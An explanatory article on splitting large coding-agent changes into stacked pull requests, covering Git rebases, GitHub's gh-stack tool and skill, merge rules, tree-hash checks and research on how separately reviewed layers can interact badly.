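# Splitting large agent-written code changes into small stacked diffs

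## Code review, large agent-written changes and stacked diffs

Stacked diffs divide one large change to a program into an ordered series of small changes, each building on the one before it. Reviewers read and approve each small change separately. Software companies used the method for years before AI systems wrote much code. It has drawn new interest in 2026 because coding agents can produce a thousand lines or more in one session, and on most teams a person still has to read those lines before they go into use. Coding agents are AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision.

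### How a change gets into a program

Most teams keep their code in Git, a program that records every version of a set of files. The agreed version is on a line of history usually called "main". To change something, a developer starts a branch, a separate line of history that begins as a copy of main, and saves the work there in steps called commits.

Suppose an online shop charges 5 dollars for shipping on every order, and a developer wants orders of 50 dollars or more to ship free. The change could be as small as this:

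```
 def shipping(total):
-    return 5
+    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

A diff shows the lines that a change adds to and removes from the code, with a plus sign in front of each added line and a minus sign in front of each removed one. To get the change into the main code, the developer opens a pull request, which presents the diff for someone to review and merge. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) distinguish five purposes that pull requests have come to serve: grouping changes for testing and merging, giving reviewers a place to inspect and discuss them, recording the reasons for a decision, recording who proposed and who approved the change, and letting outsiders contribute.

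In code review, another developer reads the diff and either approves it or requests changes. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change. It would catch a typing error that stops the shop's program from starting, and it would catch a wrong price if somebody had written a test for that price. But it can't infer that the shop's owner meant 50 dollars before tax.

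While the pull request waits, other people's work goes into main, and the branch falls behind. The usual remedy is to rebase it, which means reapplying the change on top of the newer code. If a colleague has edited the same line, Git stops and reports a conflict, which somebody has to settle. A more awkward problem can arise without a conflict. If the colleague instead edits a different file so that `total` includes sales tax, Git finds no overlap and the rebase goes through. Both diffs were correct when their reviewers read them, but with a 10 percent tax, the combined code gives free shipping to a customer who bought 46 dollars of goods.

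### Why agents deliver one large change

A coding agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. A developer describes a result, and the agent edits and tests the code until it judges the task finished. The code-hosting site GitHub sells one called Copilot cloud agent. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that when someone assigns the agent an issue (a written request or bug report), it creates a dedicated branch, opens a draft pull request and pushes commits to the branch as it works. Developers can also have it research the code and draw up a plan before anyone opens a pull request, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. Either way, one task yields one branch, so the size of the change depends on the size of the request, and people tend to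 request finished features.

In *Use Stacked Pull Requests to Make AI Code Review Managable*, the software consultant Sellers (2026) writes that a single agent session can touch the data model, a database migration, the API, the user interface, the tests and the documentation. He points out that when people wrote code by hand, a large pull request often represented several days' work. An agent writes the code faster, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the design is right, whether existing data will survive the migration and whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. All of this is hard to check in a diff of 4,000 lines, the example he gives.

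Agents deliver large changes because of how people phrase tasks and how tools map a task to a branch, not because of anything inherent in language models. Both can be changed through instructions or tool design.

GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026) found that 110 million pull requests on its platform began with an agent's draft in September 2026, about six times the March number, as EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17 percent to more than 40 percent over the same period. (Treude and Baltes date an older figure of 17 million a month to June, but the notes to an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer on the podcast AI & I date it to March, which fits the sixfold growth much better.) GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true numbers are probably higher.

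It is much less clear how many of these changes are too big to review well. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that about 87 percent of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79 percent of the rest. That gap is modest, and a change to three files may be only ten lines long. The evidence that reviewers feel short of time is better. Treude and Baltes read 50 documents published since October 2025 on how agents are straining pull requests, and found the complaint that reviewers cannot keep up in 35 of them. Vendors wrote 22 of the 50, and several of those vendors sell a remedy, but maintainers, essayists and the press also made the complaint.

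### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose the shop now wants its shipping threshold to differ by country and the checkout page to tell customers how much more they need to spend. The work has three parts: a database table of thresholds, a rule that reads the table, and a banner that displays the result.

The least disruptive way to split a change is to keep it in one pull request and make each part its own commit. A patient reviewer can then read the commits in order. But the pull request still has only one approval and one merge, so the table cannot go into main while people are arguing about the wording of the banner.

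A developer could instead open independent pull requests that each start from main and can merge in any order. This is the best arrangement for unrelated parts, such as the banner and a spelling correction on the help page. It doesn't suit the shipping feature, because the rule reads a table that does not yet exist on main. The rule's tests will fail until the table has merged, so the developer has to wait.

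A stack is an ordered series of pull requests, each built on the one below it. Each pull request in the series is a layer:

```
checkout-banner       pull request 3, built on pull request 2   (top)
shipping-rule         pull request 2, built on pull request 1
threshold-table       pull request 1, built on main             (bottom)
main
```

Each layer shows only the difference between its own branch and the branch below, so the reviewer of the rule does not see the table's lines again. GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* gives the governing principle that code may depend only on code in its own layer or a lower one. Layers merge from the bottom up, all together or a few at a time. The drawback is that a correction to the table affects every layer above it. A person or a tool then has to rebase those layers in order, which is called a cascading rebase.

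Some developers think this middle way is confused. One commenter, quoted in InfoQ's *GitHub Targets Large Merge Problem with Stacked PRs*, argued that independent changes belong in separate pull requests, and that if changes depend on each other "reviewing them separately makes no sense". This is too strong as a general rule, because a reviewer can judge whether the table has a row for every country, and whether the database change is reversible, without seeing the banner. But the commenter is right about some questions. Whether the table stores its thresholds in the correct currency unit depends on the code that reads them, which is in another layer.

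### From kernel patches to GitHub

The practice is older than the pull request. Linux kernel developers have long sent their work to maintainers as a series of patches, each a diff with an explanation attached. *Submitting patches*, in the kernel documentation, says that each patch should contain a single logical change that reviewers can verify. A developer who updates an internal interface and also writes a new driver that uses it should send two patches. One patch may depend on another if its description says so.

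The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* explains why each patch should have a single purpose. If one patch fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some data structures and reformats the code, there is a good chance that people will pass over it and lose the fix. Such a patch is a composite change, meaning one that mixes several separate purposes. The kernel developers also insist that the kernel build and run after every patch in a series, so each intermediate state, the code with only the lower layers in place, has to work. They need this because they use Git's bisect command to find the patch that introduced a fault. Bisect repeatedly halves the stretch of history under suspicion and has them test the version in the middle, so a broken version there ruins the search. The same guidance warns against splitting changes too finely, citing a developer who posted his edits to a single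 file as 500 separate patches.

Google and Meta later built review tools that support this way of working, including Gerrit and Phabricator. Evan Priestley, who co-created Phabricator's review tool, said a major reason for building it was that he spent a lot of time waiting for reviews. With a stack, he could write the second part while a colleague was still reading the first. Graphite, a company founded by former Meta engineers, brought the workflow to teams on GitHub. Without such a tool, GitHub users could imitate a stack by basing one branch on another, but they had to rebase each branch by hand whenever a lower one changed.

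GitHub then added stacks to its own product. According to InfoQ, a private preview began on 13 April 2026, with an add-on that teaches coding agents to create and manage stacks. GitHub opened a public preview on 30 July. The feature has been generally available on every github.com plan since 6 October, according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026).

The purpose of stacking has shifted somewhat. Priestley wanted to spare authors a wait. GitHub still advertises that benefit, but it also recommends stacks for people who generate a lot of code at once with agents, because an agent already works in stack order, finishing one task and then starting another that builds on it. An agent loses little by waiting, so if stacks are worth having for agent-written code, it must be mostly because they help the reviewer.

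### The expected gain and the expected costs

Advocates expect stacks to help reviewers pay closer attention. GitHub argues that people review small pull requests faster and are less likely to skim them. In August, InfoQ (2026) made the more cautious claim that stacks reduce how much a reviewer must take in at once but do not speed up review itself. That seems more accurate, since a stack contains at least as many lines as the single change it replaces. Any benefit has to come from people reading those lines more carefully or sooner. Sellers, who favours stacks, warns that five lightly reviewed pull requests are no safer than one carefully reviewed one.

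Stacking also has three drawbacks. One is that reviewers may miss a cross-change interaction, meaning behaviour, often a defect, that arises from two or more layers together and is not visible in any one of them. For example, the table in the shop's stack might store the American threshold as 5000, in cents, while the rule compares it with an order total in dollars. Each layer looks correct to its reviewer, and the rule's tests pass because they use made-up thresholds in dollars. After the merge, an order has to reach $5,000 instead of $50 to get free shipping. GitHub acknowledges that reading one change out of context can lower the quality of review, so it shows a map of the stack on each pull request. The map makes the other layers easier to find, but the reviewer still has to read them.

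Reassembly errors are faults that someone introduces while splitting, rebasing or merging the layers, so that the result differs from what the team intended or approved. How likely they are, and how easy to catch, depends on when the splitting happens. In an after-the-fact split, the agent writes the whole change first and then cuts it into layers, and it may drop a line or put one in the wrong layer. A final-state check, which confirms that the top of the stack contains exactly the same code as the original change, will expose a dropped line but not a line in the wrong layer. The check stops working once a reviewer asks for a correction, because the stack is then supposed to differ from the original. In a planned split, the developer or the agent decides on the layers before the agent writes any code, so there is no original to compare against.

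The last drawback is the extra planning. Sellers recommends that the agent propose the whole series before touching any code, and state for each pull request its single purpose, the files it may change, the tests that prove it, what it depends on and what it leaves for later. A person approves the plan, and the agent then builds one layer at a time. The person can therefore correct the design before any code is written, but the agent has to predict where the boundaries should fall and then keep to them. Sellers writes that an agent that runs past three of them has recreated the large review "under several branch names". If a boundary proves wrong at the fourth layer, the agent may have to reopen the first and rebase everything in between. An agent that writes all the code first and splits it afterwards has less to guess, because the finished code shows which parts depend on which, but it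 has to take working code apart without breaking it.

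## How an agent builds, revises and merges a stack

GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* demonstrates the whole procedure on one feature. In its example, an online shop's chat assistant replies with random canned lines, and the shop's product data sits in several unconnected parts of the program. The developers want the assistant to look up real products and show them in its answers. When they give this to a coding agent as a single task, it produces one pull request of 1,721 changed lines, and the reviewer puts off reviewing it. Any team that stacks an agent's work has to take much the same steps, though GitHub wrote the example to promote its own feature and everything in it goes smoothly.

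### Choosing the layers

GitHub divides the feature into four layers:

```
feat/grounded-ui      product cards with citations         (top)
feat/chat-grounding   chat answers from search results
feat/search-api       product search API
feat/catalog-data     product catalogue and code to read it  (bottom)
main
```

The search API accepts a search request and returns matching products. It uses the code that reads the catalogue, so the catalogue has to sit below it in the stack. The chat calls the API, and the product cards display what the chat gets back. Each part needs the one before it, so only one order is possible.

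Other features leave more freedom in how the layers are ordered. A help page about the new search, for instance, depends on none of this code. But GitHub's tool accepts only a straight line of layers, so the help page would need either an arbitrary place in the stack or, better, its own pull request. Two parts that depend on each other have to share a layer, because neither can come first.

Dependencies determine the order of the layers but not their number. In the example, a single agent writes both the chat wiring and the cards, and it could have delivered them together. GitHub separates them so that the person responsible for the interface doesn't also have to check the data flow. Sellers likewise advises that each layer hold one coherent engineering decision and warns against splitting by line count. The four layers still average about 430 lines, so at least one is a fair amount to read.

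### Changing code that other code already uses

The catalogue and the search API are new and nothing uses them yet, so main works with only those two layers merged. A change to something the rest of the program already relies on is harder to split.

Suppose the shop already had a function `find(text)`, which a dozen other places in the code call, and the developers want to replace it with `search(text, max_price)`. A single large pull request can replace the function and correct all its callers at once. If an agent replaces the function in one layer and corrects the callers in the next, the lower layer is broken, because a dozen callers refer to a function that no longer exists. The usual solution takes three steps:

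```
layer 1   add search(text, max_price) and keep find(text)
layer 2   change every caller from find to search
layer 3   delete find
```

Both functions work after the first layer. Nothing calls `find` after the second, so the third can delete it safely. The program builds and passes its tests after each layer. If there are too many callers for one review, the agent can split the second layer into several.

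Developers call this approach "expand and contract". Sellers recommends it for databases, where a careless early layer could break the version of the program that customers are using. He also mentions feature flags, switches that hide an unfinished feature until the last layer is merged.

With three steps, the agent has to maintain two versions of the same function for a while, and reviewers have to read a transition that a single large change would have skipped. Also, while the deletion in the third step waits for review, a colleague may merge new code that calls `find`. Git reports no conflict, but the deletion would now break the colleague's code. CI should catch this once someone rebases the third layer onto the newer main, provided the build or a test reaches the new call.

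Some changes have no working halfway point. Sellers counts these among the cases where a stack may be the wrong choice. He suggests that teams sometimes hold back the whole stack until reviewers have approved every layer, which keeps a half-finished feature out of main. But waiting for approval doesn't help if a layer fails its tests, because GitHub won't merge any layer above it until it passes. A change that can't be split into passing layers therefore belongs in one pull request.

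### Planning the split before the code exists

For the shopping assistant, an instruction for a planned split, adapted from the samples that Sellers and GitHub offer, might read:

```
Plan product search for the shopping assistant as a stack, with
the code that everything else needs at the bottom. For each layer,
give its purpose, the files it may touch, its tests, and anything
it leaves for later. Wait for my approval. Then build the bottom
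layer only, run its tests, and stop.
```

GitHub's *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* advises developers to review the bottom layer before the agent builds on it, because any mistakes in it will carry into every layer above. It also suggests asking the agent to confirm that the branch contains nothing that belongs in a later layer. The developer then requests the second layer, and so on up the stack.

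This makes the design easier to correct. If the catalogue stores products in the wrong form, the developer finds out after a few hundred lines, before the API, the chat and the cards all depend on it. But a developer who follows GitHub's advice exactly has to come back after the first layer at the latest, instead of handing over the whole feature and returning to a finished draft. A team could let the agent build all four layers from an approved plan without stopping, but it would lose the early check on the first layer.

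### Splitting a change that already exists

Often the large change is already there, and an after-the-fact split is the only kind available. GitHub's tutorial includes a short prompt for a branch that has grown too big, which asks the agent how to divide it into two layers. A fuller instruction for the 1,721-line change could be:

```
The branch product-search is finished and its tests pass. Divide it
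into four stacked branches: catalogue, search API, chat wiring,
interface. Leave product-search itself untouched. Build and test
every branch. At the end, compare the files on the top branch with
those on product-search, and stop if there is any difference.
```

Building a stack is simple when each file belongs entirely to one layer. In an early release of GitHub's *gh-stack* instructions for agents, version 0.0.5, the agent commits only the data files to the first branch, creates a second branch on top, commits the API files there, and continues until no files remain.

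Splitting a change is harder when one file belongs to two layers. The file that draws the chat window would probably change once to use the search API and again to show the product cards, but the finished branch contains only the final version. The agent therefore has to write an intermediate version that uses the API but doesn't yet show cards. Nobody has run that version, and the tests that passed on the finished branch don't show that it works, which is why the agent is instructed to run tests on every branch.

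GitHub's introductory page advertises the add-on both for breaking up a large diff and for working in stacks from the start. But the current edition of its agent instructions, *gh-stack*, tells agents to create the stack before they write any files, and not to build everything first and split it later. That is a sensible default for new work, though it is of little use to a team that has just received a 1,721-line change.

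### What the gh-stack skill covers

These agent instructions are a "skill", a document that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The gh-stack skill teaches an agent to use a set of commands of the same name. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as well as with GitHub's own Copilot, according to GitHub's *Roll out stacked pull requests to your organization*. For the shopping assistant, the agent would run something like this:

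```
gh stack init feat/catalog-data     start the stack
   (write, test and commit the catalogue)
gh stack add feat/search-api        start the next layer on top
   (write, test and commit the API)
gh stack add feat/chat-grounding
   (write, test and commit the chat wiring)
gh stack add feat/grounded-ui
   (write, test and commit the cards)
gh stack submit --auto              open four draft pull requests
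```

Much of the skill is about avoiding practical problems. Several of the commands normally open a menu and wait for a keypress, so an agent that runs one may wait forever. GitHub therefore lists the form of each command that runs without prompting for input. It also lists the code each kind of failure returns, so the agent can tell a rebase conflict from a network problem.

The most important rule is to make each edit on the branch for the layer it belongs to. Suppose the agent is working on the product cards, on the top branch, and discovers that the search API doesn't return pictures. GitHub tells the agent to go down to the API's branch, make the change there, rebase the layers above and then return to the cards. Changing the API on the top branch would be quicker, but the person reviewing the API would never see the change, and the person reviewing the interface would find unexplained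 API code in the diff. If the agent can't tell which layer a file belongs to, GitHub tells it to look through the file's history.

The boundaries between layers are largely a matter of judgement. GitHub's early version suggests starting a new layer when the work moves from the server to the interface or from the main logic to tests or documentation, when the next part needs a different reviewer, or when the pull request is already large enough, though GitHub gives no number for this.

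One of those signs is questionable. GitHub's tutorial on agent-written code puts the unit and integration tests for a login system in a fourth layer, above everything they test. Sellers instead advises including the tests for each layer's behaviour in that layer. His argument is stronger, because if the tests arrive last, CI will show the lower layers as passing when it has only confirmed that they didn't break the old features, and the reviewer of the login code will have no tests to read alongside it. Tests that exercise several layers together still have to go at the top, since they can't run any lower.

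The agent also has to settle rebase conflicts by itself. GitHub explains how to find the conflicting lines, edit them and continue, or how to give up and restore every branch, but the agent has to decide which of two conflicting edits is right. The tool turns on a Git feature that records how a conflict was settled and applies the same answer the next time. This saves effort in a stack, where the same conflict can return with every rebase, but Git will also reapply a wrong answer.

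Agents can't use `gh stack modify`, the command for reordering, combining and inserting layers, because it works only through an on-screen editor. An agent that has put a boundary between layers in the wrong place must instead dissolve the stack, rearrange the branches and create the stack again.

The tool generates pull request titles and descriptions from the agent's commits and branch names. These are unlikely to satisfy the reviewer in GitHub's story, who complains about an unhelpful description. Sellers recommends that each description explain the layer's decisions and dependencies, the behaviour that deserves attention, how the author tested the layer, and the limitations that a later layer will remove. He adds that a developer still has to check any AI-written description against the diff.

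### From a review comment to a new set of tests

Once the four pull requests are open, GitHub suggests reading the stack from the top down to understand its goal, then reviewing it from the bottom up. In the example, the bottom layer is the catalogue. Copilot's automatic reviewer finds two problems there, and the human reviewer agrees that both need fixing. Suppose one problem is that the catalogue accepts products without a price.

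The agent switches to the catalogue's branch, makes the code reject such products, tests it and commits the fix. The other three branches are then out of date because they still contain the old catalogue code. If the agent pushes the fix before updating them, GitHub marks the stack as diverged and blocks the merge.

A cascading rebase repairs this. In the diagram below, A, B, C and D are the original commits of the four layers and F is the fix:

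```
                      before          after
feat/grounded-ui      A B C D         A F B' C' D'
feat/chat-grounding   A B C           A F B' C'
feat/search-api       A B             A F B'
feat/catalog-data     A F             A F
```

The tool reapplies the API's commit, B, on top of F. The result, B', makes the same edit as B but has a different history, so Git treats it as a new commit. It then reapplies C on top of B', and D on top of C'. If a step causes a conflict, the rebase pauses until the agent resolves it. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests CLI commands* explains that the agent can also abort the rebase, which returns every branch to its earlier state.

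The agent then pushes the rebased branches. By default the push updates either all of them or none, so a network failure cannot leave half the stack on the old catalogue. A person can get the same result by clicking "Rebase stack" on the website. GitHub has signed commits rebased this way since October 2026, so the warning in its example that they lose their digital signatures is out of date. Some teams require these signatures as proof of who made a change.

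Pushing the branches starts CI again on every layer, as GitHub's *Managing stacked pull requests* describes for rebases on the website. Tests that passed before the fix may now fail. For example, a product card test that uses an invented product with no price will fail, although nobody has changed the cards. The agent has to correct that test in the top layer, where it belongs.

CI runs the tests four times for a four-layer stack but only once for a single pull request, and every fix to the bottom layer triggers all four runs again. After three such fixes, CI has run 16 times instead of four. GitHub suggests that organisations skip resource-intensive tests on redundant runs. The choice of which runs to skip matters because the runs on the lower layers provide the evidence that the intermediate states work.

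The right way to handle approvals is less obvious. If somebody approved the chat wiring before the catalogue changed, the lines in that pull request are the same, but they now run on a different catalogue. Some teams have GitHub cancel approvals whenever new commits arrive. With that setting on, Graphite's users can't merge a stack through its interface without a workaround, according to Graphite's *Merge pull requests*. GitHub now keeps the approvals when main has moved ahead and the stack is otherwise unchanged. That exception doesn't cover a fix like this one, so on teams that use the setting, reviewers of the upper layers may have to approve again. This is annoying when the fix is trivial but reasonable otherwise, because they approved code that relied on the old catalogue.

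### The rules for merging

GitHub holds every layer to the rules of the branch that the stack will merge into, usually main. If main requires two approvals and a passing test run, the third layer of a stack needs them too, even though it builds on the second. A layer can merge only if every unmerged layer beneath it also meets the rules. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* adds that the rules about who must approve which files also come from main, so an agent can't loosen them in the bottom layer and then merge higher layers under the looser rules.

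The stack must also have a linear history, meaning each branch contains the latest version of the branch below it. This is why the unrebased fix blocked the merge. All the branches must be in the same repository, the shared store of a project's code and history. This requirement excludes many open-source volunteers, who usually can't write to the project's repository and work in their own copy, called a fork.

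To merge part of a stack, a team must start from the lowest unmerged layer and skip none, according to GitHub's *Merging stacked pull requests*. The shop could merge the catalogue and the API now and the chat wiring later, but it couldn't merge the chat wiring alone. If someone closes the API's pull request without merging it, the two layers above can't be merged until someone rebuilds the stack.

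When a person or an agent merges several layers together, either all of them go in or none do. Busy projects often add a merge queue, which tests approved changes together before merging them. GitHub announced in October that a stack now passes through the queue as a single group, but its command reference still includes a warning that the layers may land in separate groups, so it is safer to keep each intermediate state usable.

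Merging part of a stack calls for another rebase. Many teams "squash" each pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one. After the catalogue merges, main contains a single commit, S, with the combined effect of A and F, but the API's branch still contains A and F themselves. An ordinary rebase would try to apply them again on top of S and could report conflicts with lines that are already there. According to GitHub's *FAQ*, the tool avoids this by reapplying only the commits that belong to the remaining layers, here B', C' and D'. To do so, it must identify exactly where the merged part ends. If it can't do that safely, it stops and leaves the rebase to the user.

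An agent can merge a stack itself. The command `gh stack merge --yes` runs without a confirmation prompt, and GitHub (2026) provides an interface that lets other programs merge stacks. GitHub still applies the project's rules during the merge, but if those rules don't require a person's approval, the stacking tool doesn't add that requirement.

### Checking that nothing changed along the way

Each split or rebase can introduce a reassembly error. Git makes the final-state check quick. It calculates a hash for every file, a string of characters that depends on the file's exact contents. For each folder, it keeps a list, called a tree, of the names and hashes of everything inside, and it hashes that list too. Changing a single character in a file therefore changes the file's hash and the hash of every folder that contains it. If two trees have the same hash, they hold the same files, unless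 someone has gone to great lengths to forge a match. The header of the early gh-stack skill contains one of these hashes, a 40-character string that begins `1e6d09c3`.

For the after-the-fact split of the shopping assistant, two commands are enough:

```
git rev-parse "product-search^{tree}"
git rev-parse "feat/grounded-ui^{tree}"
```

The first command prints the tree hash, which covers all the files, for the original large change, and the second prints it for the top of the stack. If the two hashes match, the agent has neither lost nor added anything overall. The comparison has to use tree hashes because a commit hash also covers the commit's message, its date and the commits before it, which are meant to differ in a stack.

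The check takes a moment and needs no judgement, so a developer or CI can run it without relying on the agent's report. But both branches must start from the same version of main. If the agent rebases the stack onto a newer main first, the hashes will differ because of other people's changes. Git hashes only what has been committed, so if the agent forgot to commit a new file, it will be missing from both branches and the hashes will still match.

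Once the catalogue's fix goes in, the hashes should differ, but the original branch is still useful for comparison. `git diff product-search feat/grounded-ui` lists the lines that differ between the two branches, which should be only the fix and the corrected test. The reviewer now has to read a short diff instead of comparing two hashes.

A planned split has no original to compare the finished stack with. Having a second agent write the whole feature in one piece wouldn't provide one, because it would name and arrange the code differently, and the hashes would differ even if both versions were correct. If the first agent forgets to handle a search with no results, comparing files won't reveal the omission. The team has to rely on its tests and on someone checking the stack against the plan.

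Once the stack exists, however, even a planned split has an earlier version to compare with. Before a cascading rebase, the developer can note the commit at the top of the stack, then compare it with the new top afterwards. If main hasn't moved, the two should differ only by the fix, so the diff would reveal any edit the agent lost while resolving a conflict. If main has moved, the diff will also contain colleagues' work, and Git's `range-diff` is a better choice because it compares the old and new stacks commit by commit.

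## What separate review of the parts can and cannot show

The final code of a stack is the starting code with each layer applied in turn. For the shopping assistant:

```
final code = cards( chat( API( catalogue( main ) ) ) )
```

Customers run only the final code, but each of the four reviews covers a single step towards it. The API's reviewer, for example, decides whether the API is a sensible addition to the catalogue beneath it. Four correct decisions of this kind don't guarantee a correct result, because the effect of a layer can depend on code in other layers. What the cards display depends on what the chat passes to them, which depends on the API and the catalogue.

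### Prices in cents, printed as dollars

The free-shipping example failed because one layer stored cents and the next expected dollars. The same mistake is harder to spot when the two layers are further apart. Suppose the shopping assistant's catalogue stores prices as whole numbers of cents, which is common practice because it avoids rounding errors. The API and the chat pass the number along unchanged, and the cards print it after a dollar sign. Only two lines matter:

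```
catalogue (layer 1)   + { name: "Blue mug", price: 1250 }
cards (layer 4)       + "$" + product.price
```

The customer sees a mug for $1250 instead of $12.50. Neither line is wrong by itself, because storing cents is fine and so is printing a dollar sign in front of a price in dollars. The agent could fix the problem in either layer. A type checker won't detect the error, because 1250 and 12.5 are both numbers. Tests that use made-up dollar prices will also pass, as they did for the shipping rule.

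GitHub's tutorial lists questions for the reviewer of each layer. For the catalogue, they are whether the types are correct, whether the code validates the data and whether the query code is safe. For the cards, they are whether every citation links to a real product and whether the code handles loading, empty results and errors. A reviewer could answer all of these correctly and still miss the problem with the price. Keeping the data flow out of the interface owner's review saves that person a lot of reading, but then nobody has to look at both lines. One person who reads all four layers in one sitting is more likely to notice the problem.

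A stack of n layers has n(n−1)/2 pairs of layers in which something like this could happen, which is 6 pairs for four layers and 45 for ten. A reviewer who compares each layer only with the one directly beneath it covers n−1 pairs, or 3 of the 6 and 9 of the 45. The problem with the mug's price is between the first and fourth layers, so this reviewer would miss it.

The pair count is an upper limit on the number of interacting pairs, since many layers are unrelated. The interactions were already present in the large change, but after the split the code involved is in two diffs instead of one. Some interactions don't belong to any particular pair. For example, if each of the four layers adds 0.3 seconds to the assistant's response time, every reviewer may find the delay acceptable, but the customer waits 1.2 seconds longer.

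It is hard to know how often real changes interact badly. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) took pairs of merged pull requests from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two together. They found one failure introduced by the combination in 834 runs. When they constructed tasks around 12 of Django's helper functions to provoke such failures, 97 percent of runs failed. They warn that the second figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is in practice. The first may be too low for stacks, because people had already reviewed those pull requests and the upper layers of a stack rely on the lower ones by design. Their method also counts only failures that a test detects, so it would miss the mug error unless a test checked the mug's price.

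### When two changes interfere

*Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (Horwitz, Prins and Reps, 1989) gives a precise definition of when two changes to a program interfere. Two programmers edit separate copies of a base program, producing variants A and B. The variants interfere if, from some starting state, a variable ends with a different value in each of the three programs. For example, if x ends as 1 in the base, 2 in A and 3 in B, no merged program can preserve both changes.

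If variants A and B of a base program don't interfere, the merged program should match A wherever A differs from the base, B wherever B differs from the base, and all three wherever they are the same. Horwitz and colleagues devised an algorithm that either produces a merged program or reports possible interference. They proved that any program it produces meets this condition from every starting state on which the base, A and B all run to completion.

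In one of their examples, the base program adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and gets 55. One variant also divides the sum by 10 to get the mean, 5.5. Another variant adds an extra 1 whenever the running total is above 5, which brings the sum to 63. A program with both edits would output a mean of 6.3, which neither programmer intended. The algorithm detects this by tracing which statements contribute to each value. In the combined program, the mean depends on the statements that add the extra 1, which are absent from the variant that introduced the mean, so the algorithm does not merge the two.

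This definition fits a cascading rebase well. When the agent corrects the catalogue after a review, the correction and the three upper layers are separate edits to the same old catalogue, and the rebase combines them by comparing lines of text. If the edits don't interfere, the upper layers still do what they did when reviewers approved them, so there is good reason to keep the approvals. If they do interfere, somebody should review the upper layers again, but Git can't distinguish the two cases.

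The test for interference fits the original stack less well, because the agent wrote the cards on top of the catalogue and there were never two separate edits to merge. For consecutive edits, Horwitz and colleagues describe how to construct, when possible, a version that has the second edit without the first. If such a version exists, the second edit didn't depend on the first and could have been an independent pull request, like the help page about the new search. No such version exists for the cards, which have nothing to display without a catalogue. The test can therefore find layers that don't belong in the stack, but it can't establish that the dependent layers work together correctly.

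No algorithm can decide in every case whether an edit changes a program's behaviour, so theirs rejects some harmless combinations to be safe. It also handles only a toy language of assignments, conditions and loops. Yang, Horwitz and Reps, in *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*, add that it does not recognise rewrites that leave behaviour the same. If a programmer tidies up a calculation without changing the answer, the algorithm may treat the answer as changed.

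Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018) applied the idea to real code in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*. In their opening example, two programmers fix the same bug in different places, each by adding 1 to a number. The merge tool reports no conflict and produces a program that adds 2. A stack under review could easily go wrong in the same way. If the catalogue's reviewer asks for prices in dollars and the cards' reviewer asks for the price to be divided by 100, an agent that follows both instructions will price the mug at 12.5 cents.

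Sousa and colleagues' tool checked 52 merges from GitHub, verified that about three quarters were free of such conflicts, and found 11 real conflicts. That rate is much higher than one in 834, partly because Sousa and colleagues looked for any output that differed from what the two edits should have produced, while Xia and colleagues counted only failed tests.

### Contracts between layers

Separate checks do add up if the parts have contracts. A function's contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-Agent*, give the rule for combining two pieces of code, F1 and F2, that run one after the other:

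```
if     {P} F1 {R}      when P holds before F1, R holds after it
and    {R} F2 {Q}      when R holds before F2, Q holds after it
then   {P} F1; F2 {Q}  when P holds at the start, Q holds at the end
```

One person can check F1 and another can check F2, and neither has to read the other's code. Everything depends on R being the same statement in both lines. For the mug, it isn't:

```
catalogue guarantees:   price is a whole number of cents
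cards require:          price is an amount in dollars
```

The rule doesn't apply here because the two statements don't match, as anyone who saw them side by side would notice. But if both contracts specified only that the price is a number, the statements would match, both reviewers would approve, and the rule would correctly guarantee only that the card displays a number. A contract is useful to reviewers only if it is exact about what could go wrong.

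*Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) includes a third element in a contract, a list of what the function may modify. Without that list, the search API could return the right products, empty the customer's basket, and still satisfy its contract.

Programmers leave many contracts unwritten. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a function that reads four bytes of data without checking that four bytes are there. This is safe if every caller has already checked, but that requirement isn't written in the code. A reviewer who sees only this function may report a bug that doesn't exist, or approve the function on an assumption that some caller breaks. The reviewer has to read the callers to find out whether they check, and in a stack the callers are often in a higher layer.

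Inferring a function's unwritten contract from its own code is risky because the contract can repeat the code's bugs. Ding and colleagues show this with a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword and, to save time, immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters. The list is incomplete, so the function wrongly rejects `nullptr`. When Claude Code derived a contract from the function alone, it included the 16 characters as if they were intended. A contract derived from the function's callers required it to recognise all the standard keywords, which exposed the bug.

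People who review a stack from the bottom up can make the same mistake. If the catalogue's code is their only guide to what the catalogue should do, they will tend to find it correct. This is a good reason to follow GitHub's advice to read the stack from the top down before reviewing it. Ding and colleagues' tool, which derives contracts mainly from callers, found 522 new bugs in agent-written systems that their developers had already tested with methods including integration tests and review by several agents. Many of these bugs may be ordinary local mistakes, so 522 isn't a count of bugs caused by interactions between parts.

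Agents often fail to agree on contracts among themselves. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) lists the "missing interface contract" among the recurring failures of agents that share a long task. In one case, one agent wrote a library and another wrote its tests without fully agreeing on which functions the library would offer. GitHub's example also gives the catalogue, the API and the interface to different agents, although they work in turn and each can read the finished code in the layers below. Writing exact contracts is harder still. In *Local Success Does Not Compose* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues asked models to write formal contracts for programs of two to five interacting functions. The headline figures on the benchmark's project page, which has the same title, are 99 percent for correct syntax and 7 percent for successful verification. The models date from 2025, and current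 ones are much stronger.

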